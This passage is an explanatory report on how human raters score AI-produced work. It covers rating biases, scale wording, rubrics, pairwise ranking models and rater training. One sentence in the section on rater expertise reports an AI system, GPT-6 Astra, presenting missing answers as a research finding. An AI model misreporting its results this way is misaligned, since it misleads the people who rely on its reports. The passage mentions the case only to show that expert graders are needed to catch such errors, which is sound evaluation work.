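The average rating can be correct even when every single score is wrong, for example if half of the raters score two points too high and the other half two points too low. Saal and colleagues therefore recommend examining the level and the spread of ratings separately. To check the level, researchers need work of known quality. Since an 8 on the nine-point scale stands for an average worker's quality, Mertens and colleagues could have slipped some average workers' answers in among the AI answers. If these had averaged 7.2, the raters would have been 0.8 points too severe on average.

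Raters may also avoid the extremes of a scale, an error called **central tendency**. This was hardly a problem here, because 27% of the scores were 9s, the top score. But a rater who has given a good answer a 9 can't score a better one any higher, so the strongest models' scores end up closer together.

Leniency depends partly on what the ratings are for. Jawahar and Williams (1997), in *Where All the Children Are Above Average*, combined 22 studies and found that ratings for administrative purposes, such as pay and promotion, were about a third of a standard deviation higher than ratings for research or employee development. On Mertens and colleagues' scale, that difference would be about 0.65 points.

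Ratings of AI work are research ratings, so this source of leniency should be absent. But participants also face no penalty for giving a 7 to a memo with a wrong total, whereas a buyer who forwards that memo to a real manager may have to answer for it. Participants might be stricter if they believed somebody would act on the work. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of them that a company will use the memos they accept.

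### Five answers to the same request

In the study by Mertens and colleagues, raters scored five answers to the same task instance, which made the answers easy to compare. Dartmouth's *Common Rater Errors* describes the **contrast effect** as rating people relative to others instead of by the requirements of the job. After reading three bad answers, a rater may consider an answer usable when it deserves a 6.

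A simple model shows the likely consequences. Suppose an answer deserves the score Q, the other four deserve M on average, and the rater gives

score = Q + c × (Q − M)

where c is the strength of the contrast effect. With c = 0.2, five answers that deserve 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 receive 3.5, 4.75, 6, 7.25 and 8.5. The average stays at 6, but the gap between the best and the worst grows from 4 points to 5. Contrast of this kind would exaggerate the differences between models without changing the overall average score. It could still change verdicts. An answer that deserves 6.8 gets 7.16 if the others average 5, which puts it above the cut-off, and 6.56 if they average 8. A model's acceptance rate then depends on which models it appears with.

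The order of the answers also matters. The first answer may set a rater's expectations, and by the fifth the rater may be tired. If the same model always came first, its scores would include any advantage or disadvantage of that position. Randomizing the order spreads this effect evenly across models but doesn't remove it from the overall average.

Mertens and colleagues used a fixed order for 12,640 of their 60,845 ratings, until February 4, 2026, and a random order afterward. They conclude that the change makes no meaningful difference to their results. That is fair for the typical task. At the median length of 2.75 hours, the fitted curves give acceptance rates of 59% with the fixed order and 61% with the random one. The slopes differ more, at −0.36 and −0.24. For a ten-minute task, the curves give 69% with the fixed order and 67% with the random one, and for a 24-hour task, they give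 51% and 55%.

The gap between the slopes is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But order may not be the cause, because the researchers collected the two sets of ratings at different times, possibly with different tasks and participants. Their main conclusion, that acceptance falls only slowly as tasks get longer, holds in both sets. Even the steeper slope is only a third of the −1.08 from the earlier study of research and software tasks.

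### Raters who gave nearly the same score to everything

Mertens and colleagues discarded 43% of their initial data, including ratings from people whose scores barely varied. Someone who gives all five answers a 7 may not have read any of them, or the answers may have been about equally good, in which case identical scores are correct. As with true and illusory halo, the scores alone aren't enough to tell which is the case.

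Removing raters who give every answer the same score can bias an acceptance rate. Suppose 100 raters each score five answers. Eighty of them give varied scores and accept 60% of the answers. Another 16 honestly accept all five with a score of 8, and the other 4 honestly reject all five with a score of 4. The correct acceptance rate is 64%, but it falls to 60% if the researchers drop everyone whose scores don't vary. If most of the uniform raters had rejected all five answers, dropping them would have raised the rate instead. The bias is likely to grow as models improve, because honest raters will more often see five good answers.

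Keeping careless raters would not help, because their scores contain no information about the work. The time a rater spent on each page helps to distinguish careless raters from careful ones who also gave uniform scores. Mertens and colleagues could report the acceptance rate with and without the uniform raters who took a reasonable amount of time, to show how much the rate depends on the rule for excluding uniform raters.

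### What the attention checks suggest

Each participant faced four attention checks. Mertens and colleagues excluded the 11.6% who failed more than one, but kept those who failed exactly one, and these people supplied about 41% of the final ratings. The researchers analyzed them separately with the model

log-odds of acceptance = a + b × log₁₀(minutes) + d × (years since January 2023)

Minutes are the time a person would need for the task, and years are the AI model's release date. For raters who failed no checks, a was .200 and d was .414, while for those who failed one, a was .385 and d was .336. The slope b was almost the same in both groups.

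The higher a might suggest that less attentive raters were more lenient. But a applies to a one-minute task and a model from January 2023, which is older than any in the study. Acceptance rates calculated for a realistic task of 2.75 hours are easier to interpret:

| Release date of the AI model | Raters who failed no checks | Raters who failed one check |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 45% | 48% |
| August 2025 | 66% | 66% |

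Raters who failed a check were more generous than those who passed to the oldest AI models, but not to the newest. When the statistical model leaves out release date, the two groups' acceptance rates for such a task are almost identical, at 60% and 61%. The groups therefore differ less in overall leniency than in how strongly their verdicts depended on which AI model wrote the answer.

Carelessness would produce this pattern. The figures for the raters who failed a check are what one would expect if they judged four-fifths of the answers as the other group did and accepted 63% of the rest regardless of quality. Such verdicts raise the acceptance rates of weak models and hardly affect models already near 63%. If this explanation is right, the 60% headline rate is about what attentive raters would have produced, but the pooled trend of .382 understates how quickly the models improved. Even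 .414 may be too low, because a rater can pass all four checks and still skim some of the answers.

The comparison can't prove that inattention is the cause. The difference in trend is about three standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance, but people who failed a check may have come from other occupations or chosen tasks on which AI has improved more slowly. The existing data allow a better test. Mertens and colleagues collected ratings of two instances of each of 5,335 tasks, apparently from two different people. In some of these pairs, one person will have failed a check and the other will not. Comparing the trends within such pairs would rule out differences in the choice of task, though not differences between the people.

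## Rating scales, rubrics and side-by-side comparison

Two raters can notice the same faults in a deliverable and still score it differently because they understand the scale differently. *Rating Scales and Shared Meaning* explains that people interpret a scale's labels and use its categories in their own ways unless they share clear definitions. To reduce these differences, researchers can attach examples to the points of the scale, replace the scale with a list of specific requirements, or ask raters only which of two deliverables is better.

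### Building a scale from examples

*Retranslation of Expectations* (Smith and Kendall, 1963) introduced the **behaviorally anchored rating scale (BARS)**, which marks its points with concrete examples, or **anchors**. The examples come from critical incidents, which are short reports of something a person did that was clearly effective or ineffective. Critical incidents are associated with *The critical incident technique* (Flanagan, 1954).

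*The Development of Performance Evaluation Scales for First-Level Army Civilian Supervisors* (Sadacca, Kralj and colleagues, 1994) shows how much work the method takes. In seven four-hour workshops, 93 supervisors wrote up 841 incidents involving civilian supervisors in the US Army. The researchers asked them to describe what the supervisor in each incident had done, along with the background and the consequences. Three psychologists separately sorted the first 350 or so incidents into categories of their own, compared the results and agreed on a common set. They then tested and revised these categories on the remaining incidents.

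In the next step, called "retranslation", new groups of supervisors assigned each incident to a category and scored how effective the behavior was. This resembles checking a translation by having someone else translate it back. The researchers built the anchors for the final 13 scales from incidents that the supervisors had placed and scored similarly. They reasoned that people who agree on an incident's category are also more likely to agree when they rate someone in that category.

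The same steps would work for AI deliverables. Suppose experienced market analysts collect strengths and faults they have seen in AI-written analyses of the cargo bike market, and group them under accuracy, completeness and clarity. Ten other analysts then assign each example to one of these qualities and score it from 1 to 9. An example becomes an anchor for accuracy if at least eight of the ten assign it to accuracy and the standard deviation of their scores is at most 1.5. These limits and the results in the table are invented.

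| Example | Placed under accuracy | Mean score | Standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every figure matches its source, and the text notes that two sources define the market differently | 10 of 10 | 8.6 | 0.5 | Anchor |
| One growth rate comes from an outdated edition of its source | 9 of 10 | 6.1 | 0.7 | Anchor |
| The market size is for all bicycles instead of cargo bikes | 9 of 10 | 2.6 | 0.7 | Anchor |
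| The analysis cites a report that does not exist | 10 of 10 | 1.2 | 0.4 | Anchor |
| A competitor's market share has no source | 8 of 10 | 5.4 | 2.1 | Dropped |
| The sales forecast is a single number without a range | 5 of 10 | 4.9 | 1.2 | Dropped |

Raters can score a new analysis by comparing its faults with these, even if none match exactly. For example, if a wrong exchange rate distorts one forecast, and the rater judges this worse than an outdated growth rate but less serious than describing the wrong market, the score should be about 4 or 5.

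Dropping the missing-source example makes the scale more consistent, but it also removes something that matters to some analysts. The analysts' scores for the example ranged from 3 to 8, perhaps because some work for firms that can't use a figure without a source. The finished scale gives raters no guidance on unsourced figures, so they will have to use their own standards.

### Whether anchors improve ratings

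*Performance Rating* (Landy and Farr, 1980) concluded that the format of a scale has little effect on the quality of ratings, and called for a halt to research comparing formats. *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed* (1974) compared two formats by having pairs of supervisors at two large hospitals rate their nurses on both Smith and Kendall's type of scale, which has behavioral anchors, and a simpler numerical scale. The anchored scale did slightly better on inter-rater reliability and raters' confidence, but not in every respect.

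Some of the benefit may come from choosing the qualities carefully rather than from the anchors. *An empirical comparison of the relative effects of rater response biases* (1974) describes a design that separates these effects by comparing anchored scales with unanchored scales for the same qualities, and with scales for qualities that the researchers simply chose in advance.

Anchors also don't guarantee that each scale's score will be useful on its own. When Sadacca and colleagues tried out their 13 scales on 53 supervisors, they concluded that the average of all 13 would be a highly reliable measure. A single average is enough for their purpose of checking a selection test, but it doesn't show whether someone plans well and communicates badly.

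Landy and Farr's conclusion may be too pessimistic for AI work. A rater with a market analysis on the screen can look for each fault that the anchors describe, whereas anchors can't help a supervisor who doesn't remember whether an employee checked the figures, or who is determined to get the employee a raise. Researchers could test this cheaply by giving anchors to a random half of the raters and comparing how closely the raters within each half agree on the same deliverables.

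One alternative to BARS is the **behavioral observation scale**, on which raters report how often an employee does something, such as checking figures against their source. Raters can't judge frequency from a single deliverable, but a researcher could count how many of a system's 100 market analyses contain only correctly sourced figures. Different formats make different demands on raters, so Pulakos (1984), in *The Interactive Effects of Format and Training on Performance Appraisal Accuracy*, designed training to fit each one. If every rater gets the same training, a comparison of formats may favor the one that the training suits.

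A **mixed-standard scale** has three statements for each quality, one each for good, middling and poor work. The statements for all the qualities are shuffled together, and the rater marks the deliverable as better than, equal to or worse than each one. To rate accuracy, the researcher could use the first three anchors in the table as the statements. An analysis rated worse than the first but better than the other two would get a 5 out of 7.

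This format also exposes contradictions. A rater may mark an analysis as better than one in which every figure matches its source, but worse than one about the wrong market. Either the rater was careless or the statements are unclear. Finley (1975) examined whether the consistency of such answers can be used to estimate a rater's reliability. In studies of AI work, a consistency check could complement attention checks, because it tests how carefully people judged the deliverable itself.

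Borman and colleagues (2001) had more success with computerized adaptive rating scales. The program shows the rater two statements about the same quality, one describing better performance than the other, and asks which is closer to what the rater saw. It then updates its estimate of the performance and chooses a new pair. For the market analysis, the first pair might describe an analysis that uses an outdated growth rate and one that covers the wrong market. If the rater chooses the outdated growth rate, the next pair would describe more accurate work.

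In Borman and colleagues' experiment, 112 people rated videos of six office workers whose performance the researchers had scripted. Standard errors were 23% to 37% smaller with their method than with two conventional formats, and the ratings were slightly more valid and accurate. The method requires many statements that experts have already scored, so preparing it for thousands of tasks would be expensive.

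### The wording of the nine-point scale

Mertens and colleagues labeled the points of their scale with general descriptions instead of examples. The table paraphrases these descriptions. The March 2026 version of the paper lists only eight labels for the nine points, but its text describes a score of 8 as average quality.

| Score | Group | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not useful | Complete rework, starting from scratch |
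| 2 | Not useful | Extensive rework of almost everything |
| 3 | Not useful | Substantial rework of most elements |
| 4 | Useful with edits | Major edits, involving substantial work |
| 5 | Useful with edits | Moderate edits, involving some work |
| 6 | Useful with edits | Minor edits, for refinement |
| 7 | Useful as is | Minimally sufficient without edits |
| 8 | Useful as is | Average quality without edits |
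| 9 | Useful as is | Superior quality without edits |

Scores from 1 to 6 measure how much work remains to be done, and scores from 7 to 9 measure how good the response is compared with a human worker's. A response can do well on one criterion and badly on the other.

Suppose an AI-written market analysis is more thorough than most analysts' work but contains one outdated growth rate. Rater G considers what has to change and, since replacing the number is a minor edit, gives the analysis a 6. Rater H gives it a 9 because few of the analysts she has worked with would have done as well. Both raters found the error and consider it equally serious, but with the cut-off at 7, G has rejected the analysis and H has accepted it.

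The top of the scale also makes sense only if average work needs no edits. In many offices, managers routinely correct competent employees' drafts. Such a draft deserves a 6 because it needs edits, but an 8 because it is as good as an average worker's. Raters from offices where managers edit a lot will face this conflict more often.

Scores are also ambiguous because raters must judge how a hypothetical manager would view the response. One rater may imagine a manager who checks every number, and another may imagine one who wants a quick overview before a meeting. A rater who considers the analysis inadequate may still give it a 7 because managers, in her experience, accept inadequate work. She would then be predicting managers' reactions correctly, but her score would overstate the quality of the analysis.

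Some neighboring labels are hard to tell apart. The original wording uses "substantial" for both 3 and 4, although 3 means the response is not useful and 4 means it is useful with edits. This doesn't affect the acceptance rate when the cut-off is 7, but it makes the average score less meaningful.

*Rating scales: Numeric values may change the meaning of scale labels* (1991) raises the possibility that a scale's numbers also affect how people interpret its labels. On the nine-point scale, someone who goes by the numbers might give a barely adequate answer a 5 because it is the midpoint, but according to the labels, a barely adequate answer is a 7 and a 5 needs moderate edits.

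*Effects of verbally labeled anchor points on the distributional parameters of rating measures* found that commonly used labels are more negative than people believe, which pushes ratings toward the high end. Six of the nine labels here describe work that isn't ready, and three of those are for work that isn't useful. At most a tenth of the ratings were 3 or lower. The AI answers may rarely have been that bad, or raters may have hesitated to label a mediocre answer not useful.

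The acceptance rates for the three cut-offs imply that about 10% of the scores were 7s ("minimally sufficient"), 23% were 8s and 27% were 9s. Most raters who accepted an answer therefore considered it at least average, so the 60% acceptance rate depends less on how they understood "minimally sufficient". It still depends on whether they considered edits or overall quality first, because the order can change a score from 6 to 9.

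Estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete depend heavily on whether success means a score of 7 or 8. Using the preliminary data from March 2026, Mertens and colleagues estimated that the leading models of mid-2024 succeeded half the time on tasks of about three hours if success meant a 7, but of only nine minutes if it meant an 8.

Asking raters two separate questions would remove much of the ambiguity. Raters could first list what has to change before anyone can use the deliverable, then compare it with an average worker's first draft. G and H would probably give similar answers to both questions, and the researchers could decide afterward how to combine the answers.

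### Rubrics and what they leave out

A **rubric** lists what a good deliverable must contain or avoid. For the market analysis, it could require a market size specific to cargo bikes, a source for every figure, and a forecast with stated assumptions. Whoever writes the rubric, rather than the rater, largely decides what "minimally sufficient" means.

*PPT-EVAL* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) provides rubrics for 120 PowerPoint tasks, such as adding an element to a diagram. AI models drafted the rubrics, and six people tested and revised them in about 150 hours of work. To evaluate the rubrics, the researchers had people create slide decks that completed 30 of the tasks to different degrees. The rubric scores had a rank correlation of .77 with the intended degree of completion.

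The rubrics could therefore recognize deficiencies that people had put in on purpose, but deficiencies that nobody anticipated are harder to recognize. Five other people who attempted the tasks got a perfect score on only 80% of them. They may have made mistakes, or some of the rubrics may have rejected good solutions.

A rubric also needs a rule for combining its items. Gandhi and colleagues distinguish critical requirements from secondary ones and, where a task has both, calculate

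score = max{0, C − 0.3 × (1 − N)}

where C is the average score on the critical requirements and N the average on the secondary ones. An analysis that meets two of three critical requirements and all the secondary ones scores 0.67. Under the rule of an earlier benchmark, Mind2Web 2, it would score 0, because a single critical requirement with a score of 0 is enough to fail. A developer who wants to measure progress will prefer the first rule. If the failed requirement is that the analysis describe the right market, the second is closer to what the analysis is worth to a buyer.

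Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google Research, developed RubricsTree to evaluate AI health advice. A panel of experts led by a physician wrote its more than 100 yes-or-no criteria after reviewing 4,000 real user queries. For each query, an AI model selects the relevant criteria. Evaluations with RubricsTree had an intraclass correlation of .876 with the ratings of six other experts, compared with .291 for an older automated method that applies broad principles.

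Both numbers compare an automated evaluator with the panel, so they don't measure how well the experts agreed with one another. Zhang and colleagues also report kappa for individual criteria, which rose from .431 to .787. This suggests that the experts answered the same specific questions as the automated evaluator. If so, the high agreement shows that the questions are clear, but not that they cover everything that makes health advice good.

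The results by category suggest a limit of yes-or-no criteria. Kappa was 1.000 for advice about users' health data but only .657 for explanations. It is harder to write yes-or-no checks for whether a worried patient will understand an explanation than for whether advice gives the right heart rate.

*FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derived its rubrics from 1,723 documents by professionals in 57 Chinese financial occupations. An AI model looked for standards that appeared in at least 60% of an occupation's documents and turned them into criteria. The researchers excluded vague statements such as "the analysis is deep and thorough". One acceptable criterion awards up to four points for listing four specific measures of an investment's risk and return.

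Criteria were revised or removed if two evaluators often disagreed on them, and a kappa of at least .75 was required. The final kappa of .76 is partly a result of this selection. It measures agreement among four AI models, and no practitioners rated the work.

These rules make the criteria consistent but probably exclude some aspects of quality. A report can list all four measures without mentioning that the fund looks safe only because the past year was calm. The 60% threshold has a similar effect because it limits the criteria to common practice, so an insight found in only the best tenth of reports can't become a criterion.

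The professionals' documents averaged 73.7 out of 100 on rubrics that did not draw on the specific human documents being evaluated. Documents from three AI agents averaged between 69.6 and 70.3, with overlapping margins of error. The agents may have come close to the professionals in quality, or the rubrics may have left out much of what made the professionals' documents better. Higher agreement among the AI judges would not help determine which explanation is correct.

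A rubric's greater consistency may not make up for what it omits. Suppose the quality of an analysis is the sum of two equally important, unrelated parts, and a rubric can check only one of them. An expert's overall rating covers both parts with a reliability of .5, so it correlates with true quality at √.5 = .71. The rubric score has a reliability of .9 but covers only one part, so its correlation with true quality is slightly lower, at √.9 × √.5 = .67.

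| Correlation with true quality | Overall rating | Rubric, parts unrelated | Rubric, parts correlated at .5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | .71 | .67 | .82 |
| Average of three raters | .87 | .69 | .85 |

If analysts who check their figures also tend to have good insights, the rubric is clearly better than the overall rating with one rater and about as good with three. Careful checking and good insight may be less closely linked in AI models than in people, as may polish and accuracy. Adding raters improves the overall rating much more than the rubric, because averaging reduces random error but doesn't supply the content the rubric leaves out.

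Researchers can look for criteria missing from a rubric by also collecting an overall rating. If several experts prefer an analysis that scores lower on the rubric, their reasons may suggest a new criterion.

### Anchors shared by related tasks

Writing a rubric for every task instance takes a lot of time in a large study. Gandhi and colleagues spent about an hour and a quarter per task. At that rate, rubrics for the 12,078 instances in Mertens and colleagues' study would take about 15,000 hours. Wang and colleagues reused criteria within an occupation, and reused criteria made up 64.7% of the total for an average task. They estimate that this cut the time per rubric from about four hours to 35 minutes, but 12,078 such rubrics would still take about 7,000 hours.

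Researchers could also use the same anchors across occupations. O\*NET groups tasks by work activity, and its broadest level has only 41 activities, such as analyzing data or information. A buyer who compares suppliers and an analyst who estimates the market for cargo bikes both analyze data. A scale for the accuracy of data analysis, with anchors from both fields, could be used to rate both the comparison and the estimate.

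If every activity required as much work as the Army's scales, the workshops to write anchors for 41 activities would take about 15,000 hours. But the researchers would only have to write the anchors once, and could then use them for any number of task instances and AI models.

The larger risk is that anchors don't fit a new setting. For example, an outdated growth rate is a minor flaw in a general overview but may invalidate an analysis used to set a price. The 1974 hospital study is mildly encouraging, because its anchored scales came from a different setting and were still slightly more reliable than the simpler scale. But both settings involved the same kind of work, and a law firm and a repair shop differ more than those two settings did.

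Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that shared anchors are more promising for ordinary reports than for documents with a regulatory or internal format. The researchers compared rubrics derived from real documents with rubrics that an AI model wrote from the task prompt alone, and measured what share of the standards in a separate set of professional documents each covered. In 30 occupations that produce types of documents common online, such as research reports, the rubrics from prompts covered 89.2% of the standards and the rubrics from real documents covered 90.7%. In 27 occupations that are more specialized, the rubrics covered 78.0% and 99.1%, respectively.

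Researchers can test a shared anchor by having people from several occupations score it. If lawyers give the outdated figure a 3 and mechanics give it a 6, the anchor doesn't mark the same point on the scale for both groups. But because both groups scored the same example, the difference measures how much stricter the lawyers are about this kind of fault, which researchers can't learn from acceptance rates for different tasks.

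Raters could supply new anchors as they work. In *Behavioral expectations* (1976), 56 students assessed 39 examples that people had given to support their ratings of someone's performance. The students' assessments closely matched the original values. If everyone who rates AI work described the feature that most affected their score, a large study would collect thousands of possible anchors, and other raters could sort and score the best of them.

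### Comparing two deliverables side by side

A rater who can't say whether an analysis is a 6 or a 7 may easily see that it is better than another one. *Is It All Relative?* (Goffin and Olson, 2011) reviewed research on how people rate themselves and others, and concluded that ratings relative to other people are often more valid than ratings on an absolute scale. This may be because people judge by comparison even when they use an absolute scale, but each rater then has to choose what to compare with.

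Side-by-side comparison cancels out differences in strictness between raters, as does having one rater score several answers. It also cancels out the difficulty of the task, because both answers respond to the same request. The result still depends on each rater's taste, such as a preference for short reports, and on random error.

The winner of a side-by-side comparison may still be useless, for example if both analyses describe the wrong market. Graders could also say whether they would use the winner as it stands, which would take little extra effort once they have read both.

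Researchers often turn the results of comparisons into scores with the **Bradley–Terry model**, which statisticians introduced in 1952. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, explain how it works on Chatbot Arena, a website where people submit a request to two AI models and vote for the better response. Every model i has a score θ(i), and the probability that it beats model j is

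P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−[θ(i) − θ(j)])

Two models with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives the stronger model a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Only differences between scores matter, so researchers fix one model's score and measure the others relative to it. They choose the scores that make the actual votes most probable. The basic formula doesn't allow for ties, so Chatbot Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss.

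By this rule, GPT-5.2 Pro's 60% wins and 14% ties on GDPval give it a win rate of 67%, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.7 over the professionals. The lead depends on which professionals made the deliverables. Suppose their typical work scores 0, a hurried professional's work scores −0.8, and the best of several professionals' attempts scores 0.8. An AI deliverable that scores 0.7 would then win 82% of comparisons with the hurried work, 67% with the typical work and 48% with the best.

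All nine comparisons for a model and task in GDPval use the same professional deliverable, so an unusually weak deliverable helps the model in all nine. Over 220 tasks, unusually weak and unusually strong deliverables largely cancel out, but the win rate still depends on the professionals' general level of skill. They were highly experienced, so a win against them means more than a win against a new employee would. The developers could measure how much a win rate varies with the choice of professional by having a second professional complete some of the tasks and comparing the two people's work.

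The model also assumes that a single score sums up each competitor, so two AI models that both win 67% of the time against professionals should win equally often against each other. This may not hold if the first beats professionals through better layout and the second through better calculations. Graders who see the two AI deliverables together may notice the first model's calculation errors more readily and prefer the second model most of the time. Researchers who want to know which of two AI models is better should therefore compare their deliverables directly.

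### How a few votes can change a ranking

Huang and colleagues tested whether removing a very small share of the votes would change the top of a ranking. Because trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, they approximated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the exact scores. The method can miss some fragile rankings, but the recalculation confirms any change it reports.

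MIT News' *Study* reports that removing two of more than 57,000 votes, or 0.0035%, changed which model ranked first on one platform. Tamara Broderick, the senior researcher, said many influential votes may have been mistakes, because people had chosen the worse response even though there seemed to be a clear answer.

Such votes matter so much because, when scores are estimated with the formula, each vote pulls on a model's score in proportion to the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the predicted probability of winning. If a model has a 95% chance of winning and wins, the difference is only 0.05. If it loses, the difference is 0.95, so the loss pulls 19 times as hard. A mistaken click for such a weak opponent therefore pulls a leading model's score down nearly twice as hard as a loss to an equally strong rival, where the difference is 0.5.

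MT-bench, another ranking in the study, was more stable. Huang and colleagues had to remove 83 of its 2,575 evaluations, about 3%, to change the top model. They think the likely reason is that MT-bench uses expert annotators and carefully written prompts. They also found that a ranking's stability depends on the gaps between scores, so a clearer lead at the top could be part of the explanation.

A ranking that two votes can change is essentially a tie for first place. The scores may still be accurate, because removing two votes barely changes them. The same distinction applies to GDPval, where each model's result comes from 1,980 comparisons. If one model's win rate is half a percentage point higher than another's, removing about 20 of the leader's wins would reverse their order. Raising Claude Opus 4.1 from 47.6% to 50% would require removing about 95 of its losses. Its score is therefore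 much less sensitive to the removal of a few comparisons than its rank among models with similar results.

The researchers suggest asking people how confident they are in each vote. For occupational tasks, a grader could mark one market analysis as slightly or clearly better than the other. If the order of two models then depends on a few slight preferences, a published ranking should show them as tied.

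## Choosing and training human raters

Even with a good scale, a rating depends on whether the rater notices what is wrong with the work. Suppose a bakery applies for a bank loan, and an AI system uses the bakery's accounts and lease to forecast its cash for the next twelve months. The table lists four flaws the forecast might have.

| Flaw | What it takes to find it |
|---|---|
| The total for March leaves out the cost of flour | Adding up the column |
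| The rent is $2,400 a month, but the lease says $2,900 | Opening the lease |
| Repayments of the loan itself are missing because they don't reduce profit | Knowing that they still reduce cash |
| August sales are as high as December sales | Knowing how a bakery's sales vary over the year |

A careful rater without accounting experience can find a wrong total and a wrong rent figure in a forecast that an experienced accountant only skims. A rater's chance of catching a flaw is the chance of looking in the right place times the chance of recognizing the problem there. For example, an accountant who looks in the right place 50% of the time and recognizes 90% of the problems there catches 45% of all flaws, while a novice who looks in the right place 90% of the time but recognizes only 60% catches 54%.

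### Who the raters are

Mertens and colleagues required only six months' experience in the occupation, along with an approval rating of at least 75% on Prolific. They turned away 13.7% of applicants for lacking this experience. An accountant with six months' experience has probably learned what a cash forecast should contain but may never have seen one fail.

GDPval was much more selective. Besides the four years of experience, Patwardhan and colleagues required applicants to have a strong résumé and pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than 10% of applicants got to write tasks. The researchers recruited additional experts from each occupation as graders, but don't say whether all of them went through the same screening.

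The Remote Labor Index relied more on training. Mazeika and colleagues describe its evaluators as trained workers and subject experts, but do not state a minimum level of experience. Before starting, evaluators studied videos and documents about the procedure and common faults in AI work, such as unreadable text in images or a house that looks different in each view.

Teaching raters about common faults can draw their attention away from other faults. *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983) describes experiments in which people heard a different list in each ear and had to follow one. They detected about 80% of the target letters in the ear they were following and only 23% in the other. Rating finished work is much slower and more complex, but an evaluator looking for garbled text may still overlook a missing file. The list of common faults also needs updating as AI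 systems change.

Little direct evidence shows whether expertise changes how people rate AI work. Mertens and colleagues verified the work experience of some participants, whose responses did not differ meaningfully from those of participants who had passed only indirect checks. This suggests that few participants had invented their experience, or that inventing it made little difference. The comparison doesn't show how a worker with ten years' experience would have rated the same answers.

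In their data, a rater who is 20 years older than another accepts about three percentage points more answers, after accounting for education, income and other characteristics, but not occupation. This small difference may arise because older raters have more experience, or because they work in occupations where the AI answers are better.

Some errors take expertise to detect. When GPT-6 Astra presented missing answers as a finding about other AI models, Epoch AI's graders recognized the mistake, but a reader who had never run such an experiment could easily have believed the report. To measure how often non-experts miss such errors, researchers could give the same deliverables to outsiders, recent entrants and veterans of an occupation, then compare how often each group accepts the work. With 400 independent ratings per group, a gap of ten percentage points between two groups' acceptance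 rates would be about three times its standard error.

### Teaching raters a common standard

**Frame-of-reference training** teaches raters to apply the same standard to the same work. According to *Beyond rating accuracy* (2024), Bernardin and Buckley proposed it in 1981 because training against rating errors had produced inconsistent results. Baker and Dismukes (2002), in *A Framework for Understanding Crew Performance Assessment Issues*, explain how it could work for airline instructors who grade crews in a flight simulator. For cash forecasts, their procedure would look roughly like this:

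1. Several experts score a set of practice forecasts independently, discuss their differences until they agree, and write down their reasons.
2. A trainer explains the scale to the new raters, with examples of poor, average and excellent work.
3. The raters score practice forecasts on their own, including at least one at each of these levels.
4. The trainer compares each rater's scores with the experts' and explains the experts' reasons.
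5. The raters practice on new forecasts, and only those whose scores come close enough to the experts' start on the real work.

The comparison with expert scores is the crucial part. Baker and Dismukes note that several airlines instead had instructors compare their scores with one another and resolve differences by discussion. Suppose three trainees give the forecast that omits loan repayments a 7, a 7 and a 6, while the experts gave it a 3. After a discussion, the trainees may all agree on 7, which is four points too high. Another class that includes a good accountant may agree on 3, and the two classes would apply different standards from then on.

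Experts can agree closely enough for their scores to serve as a standard for checking other raters, at least under favorable conditions. In Borman's (1977) *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, 14 expert judges rated videotaped performances with a median intraclass correlation of .97. Borman then used their average scores to check the accuracy of 146 students' ratings.

Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, pooled the research on four kinds of training. According to Baker and Dismukes, frame-of-reference training improved the accuracy of ratings the most, while training in observation, such as how to take notes, most improved what raters noticed. Raters of the bakery forecast would need both, because a shared standard for scoring wrong rents helps only if they open the lease and find the errors.

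Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, included more than four times as many studies and confirmed that frame-of-reference training works, though it improves some kinds of accuracy more than others. One of the largest gains was in "differential accuracy", which Borman measured as the correlation between a rater's scores and the experts'. High differential accuracy is useful for ranking AI systems but doesn't guarantee a correct acceptance rate, because a rater who scores everything two points too high can still correlate perfectly with the experts. Researchers who train raters should therefore also report how far the raters' scores are above or below the experts' on average.

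Training may do less for people who are already experts. Maniar's *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity of technical skill assessments* randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training and had them rate trainees' suturing and knot tying. The training had no significant effect on the assessments. Surgeons may already share a standard for a good knot, but a trial this small could probably detect only a large effect.

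*The Effect of Ability and Motivation on the Accuracy of Performance Evaluation* casts more doubt on brief training in general. In its experiment, neither the raters' ability nor their motivation significantly affected accuracy. The author concluded that training can hardly change ability, and that short programs probably help mainly by motivating raters. If so, an hour of training won't teach a novice accountant to recognize missing loan repayments.

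The training time per rating also depends on how many answers each person rates. An hour of training for every participant in the study by Mertens and colleagues would have taken about 12,000 hours, and each person would then have rated only five answers. A shorter exercise may provide part of the benefit. *Rater training* separated the components of frame-of-reference training in an experiment and found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy even compared with a rigorous control group. Participants could score two practice answers and see the experts' scores before rating the real ones.

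### Why warning raters about errors can backfire

Many older training programs tried to remove halo and leniency directly. Trainers showed raters what a suspicious pattern of scores looks like and encouraged them to vary their scores across qualities and give fewer high scores. Raters can follow this advice without looking at the work more carefully.

Bernardin and Pence reported in 1980 that error training taught raters a new way to distribute their scores without making the scores more accurate. For example, suppose a forecast deserves an 8 for arithmetic, an 8 for completeness and a 7 for clarity. A rater who gave these scores at first may worry that their similarity looks like halo and change them to 8, 6 and 4. The new scores show less apparent halo but are wrong by an average of 1.7 points.

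Pulakos randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both or neither, and had them rate videotaped performances. The accuracy training resembled frame-of-reference training because it taught people what each part of the scale meant and which behavior to look for. It made ratings more accurate and less lenient. Error training, which warned people about rating errors, reduced halo but had no effect on leniency or accuracy. People who received both kinds of training were less accurate than those who received accuracy training alone.

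Such warnings would be especially risky in studies of AI progress. As AI systems improve, more of their work deserves high scores, and raters who feel obliged to use the whole scale will hide some of the improvement.

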